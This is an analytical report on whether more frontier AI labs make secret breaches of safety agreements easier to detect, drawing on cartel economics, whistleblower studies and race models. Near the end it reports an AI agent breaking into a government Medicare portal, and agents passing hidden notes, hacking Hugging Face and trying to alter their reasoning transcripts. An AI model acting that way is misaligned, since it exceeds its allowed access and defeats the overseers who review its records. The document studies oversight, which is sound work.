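A larger number of customers makes cheating easier to detect, because random variation averages out. With ten sellers, raising the number of customers from 100 to 400 lowers the amount a cheater can safely gain from each rival from 5.4% to 2.4%. Rivals also hear about secret discounts from customers. If there is a 1% chance that a rival hears about any one discount, the chance that it hears about at least one is 63% when 100 customers get the discount and more than 99.99% when 1,000 do. The formula is the same as for independent rivals, except that the exponent is the number of customers. For an AI lab, the equivalent would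 be the number of suppliers, contractors and clients who come into contact with the forbidden project, and a lab can keep that number small however many competitors it has.

Stigler's data also suggest that the number of sellers matters less than one might expect. Among 345 American radio stations, advertising rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations. Stigler thought the evidence favoured the theory but was not strong.

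### What labs can see of their rivals

If a lab has agreed to limit its training and then releases a model far better than its declared work should allow, its rivals have grounds for suspicion. This is the closest equivalent in AI to a lost customer as a sign of cheating. Rivals can also watch how often the lab releases models, what it charges and which clients switch to it.

But labs release only a few major models a year, so the evidence their rivals have is closer to that of the player who has lost 20 rounds than the one who has lost 400. An honest lab that has a very good idea may look just like a cheater. More watchers also mean more false alarms. If each rival independently has a 2% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest lab in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 10% with six labs in total and 23% with 14.

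Hiring and large purchases give earlier clues. A lab may notice that a competitor is recruiting specialists in something the agreement restricts, or hear about it from a candidate who turned the job down. Labs also share suppliers of chips, electricity and training data, so a lab that can't get the capacity it wanted may learn which competitor did. Different labs will pick up different clues, so extra rivals add more here than they do when everyone tests the same public model. But the clues are ambiguous, because a lab can use the same chips to serve its customers or to train a forbidden model.

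All of these signals are weakest when a lab keeps the model to itself. A firm that cheats by cutting prices has to sell something to profit, but a lab could use a secret model to speed up its own research for months before any customer saw a result. Its rivals might eventually work out what had happened, but too late to count towards p.

Stigler expected agreements to be less workable when it isn't clear what the members should agree on, and gave the direction of research as an example. Labs that want to police each other would do better to limit things that leave traces outside the company than to promise general restraint in research.

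### What happens when observers disappear

It is hard to measure how much observers deter misconduct, because observers tend to go where they expect to find it. Several studies avoid this problem by looking at cases where observers left for reasons unrelated to misconduct.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines how companies behaved after American local newspapers closed. The study covered 33 closures affecting 45 counties, according to an interview about it published by Good Jobs First, a group that monitors corporate misconduct. The sample contained 26,450 violations of federal rules between 2000 and 2017, at 10,647 factories, shops and other sites. In the three years after a closure, violations at local sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with sites elsewhere.

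A failing local economy could have caused both the closures and the misconduct. To rule this out, Heese and colleagues also looked at closures caused by the spread of Craigslist, which took over much of the newspapers' classified advertising, and again found more misconduct. They could count only the violations that regulators caught, so the real increase may have been larger.

The effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, and losing one made little difference where others remained. If this holds for AI labs, a first capable observer adds a lot to deterrence and a tenth adds little. That pattern looks more like the column for rivals with the same evidence, where p levels off, than the column for independent rivals. The comparison is loose because a newspaper doesn't compete with the companies it covers and can publish what it finds.

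Studies of financial analysts support the same conclusion. When two brokerage firms merge, they often have two analysts covering the same company and let one go, for reasons unrelated to that company. Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that lost an analyst this way produced worse financial reports, especially if their shareholders had weak rights. The effect was about ten times as large as simple correlations between coverage and reporting quality would suggest. Chen, Harford and Lin (2015), in *Do analysts matter for governance?*, studied brokerage closures as well as mergers and found that analysts help stop managers from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense.

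Observers can also change the form that misconduct takes. In a separate study, Irani and Oesch examined how managers make profits seem higher, either by adjusting accounting estimates or by changing real decisions, such as postponing useful research until the next quarter. After their company lost an analyst, managers manipulated the accounting more and real decisions less. Analysts had apparently pushed some managers towards changing real decisions, which is harder to see in the accounts. Both effects were stronger at companies that few analysts covered. Labs that know their rivals are studying their products might similarly move their cheating to models they never release.

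### What the labs share now

The main channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats from outsiders who try to break into models or manipulate them;
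- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. Two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not members of the Forum.

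The agreement isn't meant to catch members who break their commitments. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information, such as improving safeguards and designing tests, but checking whether another member has kept its commitments is not one of them. The paper also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority that oversees it. It warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. If members used the channel to police one another, they could therefore lose the safety information they now get from it.

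Labs have also tested each other's models. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer many factual questions. So rivals can find problems in each other's models when they have access. But each company chose which models to open up, and testing those wouldn't reveal whether it had a secret model.

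In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed a much larger version, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). With Musk's own company, that makes eight or nine labs, and there would be 56 or 72 testing relationships if each tested all the others. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Among other things, somebody has to require the companies to fix what the testers find.

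A standards body might do some of this with fewer relationships. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three labs first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government.

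Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Those auditors might discover a violation, but the plans reported in September did not specify any enforcement powers.

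The labs' model for the new authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA comes close to the single monitor in Diamond's argument. It inspects its members' records and can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Federal law also requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. Nothing comparable would require a lab to join the new authority, so a lab that planned to cheat could stay out.

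## Do more labs mean more leaks?

Rivals can't see a model that a lab never releases, but the people who build it can, and any of them might tell a regulator, a journalist or a friend at another company. A leak from inside has to come from somebody who knows about the violation, and those people work for the cheating lab or its suppliers. A new lab elsewhere doesn't add to their number, so more labs don't necessarily mean more leaks or a higher p.

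Let q be the chance that any one insider exposes the violation in a given year, and N the number of insiders. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it within the year is **1 − (1 − q)^N**. The formula doesn't include the number of labs, n. If q is 0.1%, the chance is 18% with 200 insiders and 5% with 50.

More labs may make each secret safer by reducing N, the number of people who know it. For example, if 1,200 researchers are spread evenly across the labs and everyone on a lab's research staff would know about its violation, doubling the number of labs halves N.

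| Labs (n) | Insiders at each lab | Chance that one cheater's secret leaks within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 18% |
| 14 | 86 | 8% |
| 24 | 50 | 5% |

If every lab cheated, there would be 1,200 insiders in either case, and a 70% chance that at least one of them talked. The public might hear of as many leaks from 24 labs as from six. But a lab deciding whether to cheat cares about its own secret, which is safer when fewer people share it.

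This assumes that a smaller lab can run the forbidden project with fewer people. If the project takes 200 researchers, a lab with 86 can't attempt it. If new labs hire newcomers instead of dividing up the existing workforce, N and the risk both stay the same at the older labs.

The insiders also have to talk soon enough. Gan's example leaves 5.74 months for detection after two years, and 200 insiders give a 9% chance of a leak in that time. Reaching the 32% threshold within a year would take nearly 400 insiders.

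### How long people keep secrets

The 0.1% rate is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate q from real cases, in order to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out by now. In the model, any leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the conspiracy. If the number of conspirators stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is

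**L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)^N))**

For 200 insiders and a q of 0.1%, this gives 17% in the first year, close to the 18% from the simpler formula.

Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had been at least 50% likely to come out by the time it did.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated q per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
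| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

If 411,000 people shared a secret, as many as NASA employed at its peak, it would almost certainly leak within four years even at the lowest rate. But a lab's secret would involve far fewer people. With 200 insiders, the lowest rate gives a 0.08% chance of a leak per year, and the FBI rate gives about 5%. At the FBI rate, the chance of a leak within a year would reach the 32% threshold with roughly 1,600 insiders.

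These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at conspiracies that came to light, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. That would make q too high. But Grimes also deliberately counted everyone at an institution as a conspirator, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, which makes q too low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the PRISM figure is based on everyone at the agency. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives a q of 0.04%, a hundred times the published figure, and if 120 knew, it gives the 0.1% assumed here.

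Robbins also describes a calculus error. For conspiracies whose members die off, the original graph showed the chance that the secret had been exposed by a given time eventually falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

Another objection, which Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith, matters more for AI labs. The three people who exposed these secrets worked at or for the institutions and found out what others were doing, but none of them was a conspirator. So N should include anyone close enough to notice, such as the engineer who sees that a computing cluster is busy or the accountant who pays for it. A lab can reduce N by telling each person as little as possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues,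 2024) lists secrecy measures and a small organisation as ways to evade whistleblowers.

A leak also has to convince people. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that changed few minds, and notes that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they succeed.

### Why cartels are a poor guide

Price-fixing cartels seem to offer better evidence that more members mean more informers. Many competition authorities run leniency programmes, which cancel or reduce the fine of a member that confesses. *Who Blows the Whistle on Cartels?* (Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro, 2023) studied 132 cartels that the European Commission penalised between 1996 and 2020. Of these, 74% came to light after a member applied for leniency. The share was 53% under the first version of the Commission's programme and 98% under the third.

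The cartels had seven members on average, counting companies under the same owner as one. If each member has a 5% chance of confessing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% in a cartel of two and 30% in a cartel of seven.

*An Experimental Study of Leniency Programs* (Hamaguchi and Kawagoe, 2005) supports this. It compared cartels of two and seven players in a laboratory experiment, and more of the larger ones broke up. But a study of South Korean cartels, cited by Jiménez and colleagues, linked smaller cartels to more leniency applications.

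One possible explanation is that experimenters set the size of the cartels they study, while real companies choose their own partners. In Bos and Harrington's model (*Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, 2014), the threat of enforcement makes the largest stable cartels smaller, because some small firms no longer join. The large cartels that still form may have members with unusually good reasons to trust each other.

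Whichever result is right, it doesn't carry over directly to a safety agreement. Every member of a cartel knows the secret, and the victims are its customers. When one lab secretly breaks a safety agreement, only that lab knows, and the other labs are the victims. Going from six labs to 14 therefore adds eight possible victims but doesn't add anyone who could confess to the violation.

The complying labs are more like the competitors that a cartel leaves out. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) lists upset competitors, along with buyers' complaints and leniency, as common reasons why authorities start to suspect a cartel. Employees may also become suspicious, for example if a sales representative is told not to bid for certain customers. An engineer asked by a manager to leave a training run out of the records would have similar grounds for suspicion.

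The cartel evidence does apply when several labs cheat together. Three labs might agree to hide the same kind of incident from their auditors, or pool their chips for a forbidden training run. Each could then expose the others, and a regulator could offer immunity to the first to confess. If each independently has a 5% chance of confessing in a year, the chance that at least one of the three does is 14%, whether the rules cover six labs in total or 14.

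Jiménez and colleagues found that ringleaders were less likely than other members to confess first, but more likely to confess after someone else had. A regulator might therefore do best to approach the labs that only went along with the plan. It would have to act early, because cartel members often apply for leniency long after the cartel has collapsed.

### What travels between labs

More labs do give people more places to take what they know. A researcher who leaves a cheating lab has one rival to join if there are two frontier labs, and 13 if there are 14. Suppose 20 of the 200 insiders leave in a year, and each one who joins a rival has a 2% chance of revealing the violation there. If two join rivals, the chance that at least one reveals it is 4%. If ten do, it is 18%, the same as the chance of a leak from all 200 insiders in the original calculation.

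Researchers often move between labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80% of the people who had joined at least two years earlier, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. On those figures, secrets would pass more easily from OpenAI to Anthropic than in the other direction. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited much of its new superintelligence team from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI.

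People also talk to competitors without changing jobs. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the American steel industry. Over the previous year, 83% had given technical information to someone at another steel company. But they mostly traded in their employers' interest, giving help when it would do their company little harm and they could expect a favour in return. Such a manager would be very unlikely to share evidence of a serious violation by their own company.

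In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly such information spreads. Rivals generally knew about a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. News that slow would often arrive too late in Gan's example, which allows 12 months at most. If news reached rivals at random times, after 15 months on average, it would have a 55% chance of arriving within 12 months and a 32% chance of arriving within 5.74 months.

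That would be just enough for deterrence, but the firms in Mansfield's data were guarding ordinary commercial plans. A lab breaking an agreement would take more care. It is also unclear how much sooner the news would arrive with 14 labs than with six.

Employers try to slow the movement of staff between labs. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, but Britain enforces some. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some departing staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year, which is longer than a lab might need to benefit from cheating. Lawsuits may also make new recruits careful about what they say. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain trade secrets.

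Information can also leak through suppliers. If 14 labs rely on the same few data-centre operators and data-labelling companies, a supplier that learns of a violation at one lab probably also serves several of that lab's rivals. Labs take this risk seriously. After Meta bought 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. But a supplier that serves many labs also has more business to lose if it becomes known for leaking.

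### Who speaks up, and at what cost

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than industry regulators (13%), the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). These are shares of discovered frauds, so they don't show how many stayed hidden.

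Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. In 45% of cases, the employee stayed anonymous. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers legal protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under American law, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in the sample who won these cases collected $46.7 million on average.

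If a reward tripled q from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of a leak within a year would rise from 18% to 45% with 200 insiders, and from 5% to 14% with 50. A reward could therefore matter more than any likely change in the number of labs, but it would have to be large. A reward of 30% of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $300,000, which is less than many frontier researchers earn in a year.

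California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

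An engineer on a secret training run may have no safety duties, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct. But breaking a voluntary agreement isn't illegal in itself. The labs could close part of this gap by writing the agreement's limits into their published safety frameworks, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting both employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety or violations of federal law.

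Contracts can keep people quiet even where the law would protect them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

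Some researchers have resigned publicly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to products. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter in February 2026. Both were unhappy with their companies' priorities, but neither disclosed a secret project.

More labs may make speaking up less risky, because a whistleblower has more places to work next. If each rival has a 20% chance of being willing to hire someone who exposed their last employer, the chance that at least one would is 20% with two labs, 67% with six and 95% with 14. These figures are probably too high, because although rivals would benefit from the disclosure, they have secrets of their own and may all be wary of the same person.

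### When nobody inside knows yet

An insider can't report something that nobody at the lab has noticed. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible government agency on September 10, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, three months after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

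The breach was an accident, not a defection, and the number of labs did not affect the delay. For most of the first eight weeks, there may have been no human insider who knew about it and could have leaked it. Another four weeks passed before OpenAI sent the email. Even if 50 employees knew throughout those four weeks, a q of 0.1% per employee per year gives only a 0.4% chance of a leak in that period.

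Future violations may need few human insiders, even when they are deliberate. If AI agents did most of the work on a forbidden project and only ten people knew about it, the chance of a leak would be about 1% a year. Inspectors could interview staff regularly, as Wasil and colleagues suggest for cases where a lab might stop employees from making contact, but there would be few people to ask. They would therefore need to examine the agents' records, which can be misleading. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another for months before they hacked Hugging Face. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said the agents had also tried to alter the transcripts of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

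## How does the number of labs change the stakes, and which effect wins?

Inspectors, rivals and insiders all affect p, the chance that someone discovers a defection in time. But p deters a lab only if it reaches the deterrence threshold, g/(g + l), and an additional lab can also change that threshold by changing what a cheater gains (g) or stands to lose (l).

### A price cartel with more members

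Economists have studied this problem most closely among companies that fix prices. Suppose n identical companies agree on a high price and share a total profit of M in each period. Each values next period's profit at δ times this period's, where δ is the discount factor. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes all the customers for one period. The others then start a price war that permanently wipes out everyone's profits.

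- A company that keeps to the agreement earns M/n in every period. Counting later periods at their discounted value, this adds up to (M/n)/(1 − δ).
- A company that undercuts the others earns M once and nothing afterwards.
- Keeping to the agreement pays at least as much when (M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M. Dividing by M and rearranging gives **δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**.

The minimum discount factor for collusion is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three, 0.83 for six and 0.93 for 14. With two companies, a cheater doubles its profit for one period and gives up half the market, while with six it multiplies its profit by six and gives up only a sixth of the market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, lists the number of competitors first among the factors that matter for collusion.

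The formula assumes that the others always notice cheating. If they notice only with probability p, the cheater weighs an extra M − M/n now against a p chance of losing its future share, which is worth δ(M/n)/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay when p ≥ (n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.9, the detection probability has to be at least 11% with two companies, 22% with three and 56% with six. With ten it has to be 100%, and with more than ten even certain detection isn't enough to deter cheating.

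This case is extreme because it assumes a total price war. Suppose instead that the companies choose how much to produce, and that after someone cheats they return to ordinary competition, which still leaves them some profit. If the price starts at 12 above cost and falls by 1 for each unit produced, two companies earn 18 each when they cooperate and 16 each when they compete. Six companies earn 6 each when they cooperate and 2.9 each when they compete. Going from two companies to six raises the cheater's one-period gain from 2.25 to 6.25 and its loss in each later period from 2 to 3.1. Because the gain grows proportionally more than the loss, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.53 to 0.67.

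### Dividing control among more labs

The same thing can happen in Gan's example of two countries that pause AI development. Gan models only two players, but the payoff formulas also work for n labs if the labs split control of the technology n ways. A lab that breaks out in secret gets all of it, so its payoff stays at 3.2. A lab that complies gets 0.9 × (1 + 4/n) − 0.2, which falls from 2.5 with two labs to 1.3 with six. The gain from cheating is **g = 2.5 − 3.6/n**, and the loss if caught is **l = 0.9 + 1.2/n**.

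With two labs, g is 0.7, l is 1.5 and the threshold is 32%. The threshold rises to 50% with three labs and 63% with six, because each lab has a smaller share to protect and a larger share to take from the others.

Gan's results for countries with unequal stakes suggest the same. If one of the two countries would get only 40% of the control in an open race, cooperation can last only until month 2.9, compared with month 18.9 if they would split control equally. Three equal labs would get 33% each, and by the same formulas they would need at least 14.4 months to respond to a breakout. They have only 12 months at the start, so they couldn't sustain an agreement at all if each paid as much for monitoring as a country does in the example. Sharing one inspector might lower that cost.

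More labs could also make an open race more dangerous, which would raise l. The calculation keeps the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40% however many labs take part. Raising that chance to 80% for six labs lowers their threshold from 63% to 52%, still well above the 32% threshold for two labs.

The calculation also assumes that the other labs restart their own programs when they catch the cheater. They have less reason to do so as their shares shrink.

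### What racing labs gain from speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies labs that race openly to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers use the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier have better odds.

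Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. This is the lab's hurdle, and it equals **Nr + κ(N − 1)π**. Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The formula takes three steps:

- A lab that finishes a month earlier gains r because it gets its money sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N because it takes some of its rivals' chances of winning.
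- By speeding up alone, it adds only 1/N of the danger that the whole industry would add by speeding up together.
- The lab accepts a month of delay only if 1/N of the industry-wide reduction in danger is at least as large as the gain it gives up. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

With a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth three times the value that each lab keeps anyway, the results are:

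| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

A hurdle of 5% means that a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month multiplies everyone's chance of survival by about 1.05. Four labs already use as much computing power for capability research as the fixed safety budget allows, so adding a fifth lab doesn't change the pace. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits, the hurdle would be 0.25%. The labs would use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

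These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The model is useful for estimating the direction and rough size of the change when a lab joins or leaves.

Even the direction of the effect depends on how each new lab is assumed to change the danger. In the main version, an industry moving at a given speed is equally dangerous whether it has two labs or five, so each lab accounts for less of the danger as others join. In a variant, every new lab adds danger of its own. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, up to five labs, because more labs are taking risks.

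*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power. This paper's model instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, which can spend them on speed or safety. Dividing the pool among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds.

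They also find a critical market size above which companies expect to lose from achieving AGI rather than benefit, but race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In an industry that large, an agreement to slow down would be worth more to every company, and a cheater would lose more if the agreement collapsed. That would lower the deterrence threshold, so fragmentation can move it in either direction.

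The two models differ on whether one lab's restraint encourages others. Dziuda and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one company can credibly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. Any prize is enough with two labs, but it must be worth more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four, and 24 times with six. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. A much larger slowdown gets a better response. If one of three labs cuts its research share to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%.

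### How much a secret head start is worth

Gan's racing labs have no agreement to break and nothing to hide, so the hurdle measures the temptation to race rather than to cheat. But Gan notes that if every lab slows down equally, their relative positions don't change, and a secret advance still improves a cheater's odds. Under the contest formula, a 12-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 2.5.

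| Labs (n) | Chance of winning if all comply | Chance with a secret 12-month lead | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 3 | 33% | 55% | 22 |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 16 |
| 14 | 7% | 16% | 9 |

Here a secret lead is worth less when there are many labs. With 14 labs, the cheater is ahead of 13 rivals instead of one, but any of them could still win. If l stayed the same, 14 labs would be easier to deter than two.

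The number of labs also changes what a cheater loses if caught. If catching a cheater ends the common rule and starts the open race from Gan's model, the threshold is 34% with two labs, 31% with three and 30% with four, ignoring the value of finishing sooner. The gain from cheating hardly changes between two labs and four, but an open race becomes more dangerous with more labs, which keeps the loss high.

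So a larger group of labs raises the threshold steeply if a secret lead wins everything, but hardly at all if the lead only improves the cheater's odds. The winner-takes-all case would be more realistic if a lab could use a secret model to improve its own research so quickly that nobody could catch up. A head start would be worth less if customers could easily switch to whichever company had the best model the following year.

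### When rivals cannot see progress

The value of a secret head start also depends on how long it stays secret. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this in a model of two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is no risk of disaster as long as neither company's capabilities get ahead of it. Once either company's do, the risk rises with the size of the gap, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's do.

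If the danger is low, the only stable outcome of the main kind studied is for both companies to race at full speed. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can keep pace with safety research without a regulator. In between, both outcomes are stable, so the companies could either race or cooperate under identical conditions. Faster safety research and more patience favour cooperation.

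These results assume that each company can see the other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before a company deploys them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheater can build before its rival can respond, so cooperation is harder to sustain. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed work, and a company that does so for a year gains six months.

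The model has only two companies, so it can't show how the number of labs affects this, but it does link g and p. Slower detection lowers p, the chance of finding a cheater in time, and raises g by letting the cheater build a larger lead. If labs in a bigger group take longer to notice a defection, the threshold rises while p falls.

An older model led to nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to go faster. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information can also increase it, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to skimp on safety. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, found this counter-intuitive. One objected that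 a lab's leaders might suddenly invest much more in safety if they came to believe their work could soon be catastrophic.

The two models disagree because their players have different options. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use news about a rival only when making that choice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep adjusting, so each can threaten to speed up if the other does, and the threat works only if they can see each other. Labs that have signed an agreement can also keep adjusting, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for them.

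### Adding the effects together

The table below combines two of the detection methods from earlier sections. Inspectors make two visits per period to labs chosen at random, and rivals may also notice a violation.

If each rival has an independent 5% chance of spotting a defection, the cheater escapes only if the inspectors and all n − 1 rivals miss it. The detection probability is then **p = 1 − (1 − 1.8/n) × 0.95^(n − 1)**. If each rival instead divides a fixed amount of attention among the others, together they catch the cheater about 5% of the time, and **p = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 1.8/n)**. The last column is the threshold from Gan's two-country example when n labs divide control equally.

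| Labs (n) | p with independent rivals | p with rivals on a fixed budget | Threshold if a breakout wins everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 91% | 32% |
| 3 | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 48% | 57% |
| 6 | 46% | 34% | 63% |
| 7 | 45% | 29% | 65% |
| 10 | 48% | 22% | 68% |
| 14 | 55% | 17% | 69% |
| 20 | 66% | 14% | 71% |

As the number of labs grows, p falls at first, whether rivals are independent or on a fixed budget, because each lab gets fewer inspections. With independent rivals, p is lowest at seven labs and then rises as the extra watchers make up for the missing inspections. With rivals on a fixed budget, p keeps falling.

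If the stakes don't change and the threshold stays at 32%, independent rivals provide enough deterrence for a group of any size. Rivals on a fixed budget provide enough only for groups of up to six labs. The result therefore depends on whether a lab can start watching a new rival without watching the others less.

If the gain from cheating doubles, the threshold rises to 48%, and a group of six is no longer deterred in either case. With independent rivals, deterrence fails for groups of five to nine and narrowly succeeds at ten. With rivals on a fixed budget, it fails for every group larger than three. The White House Accord, which six companies signed, is therefore close to the worst size for an agreement policed this way, even if the companies monitor one another independently.

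If a lab that breaks out wins everything, the threshold also rises with n. Deterrence works with two or three labs but fails with four. It works again only at 24 labs if rivals are independent, and never if they are on a fixed budget. In this case, for a realistic number of labs, the effect on the stakes outweighs any benefit from extra watchers.

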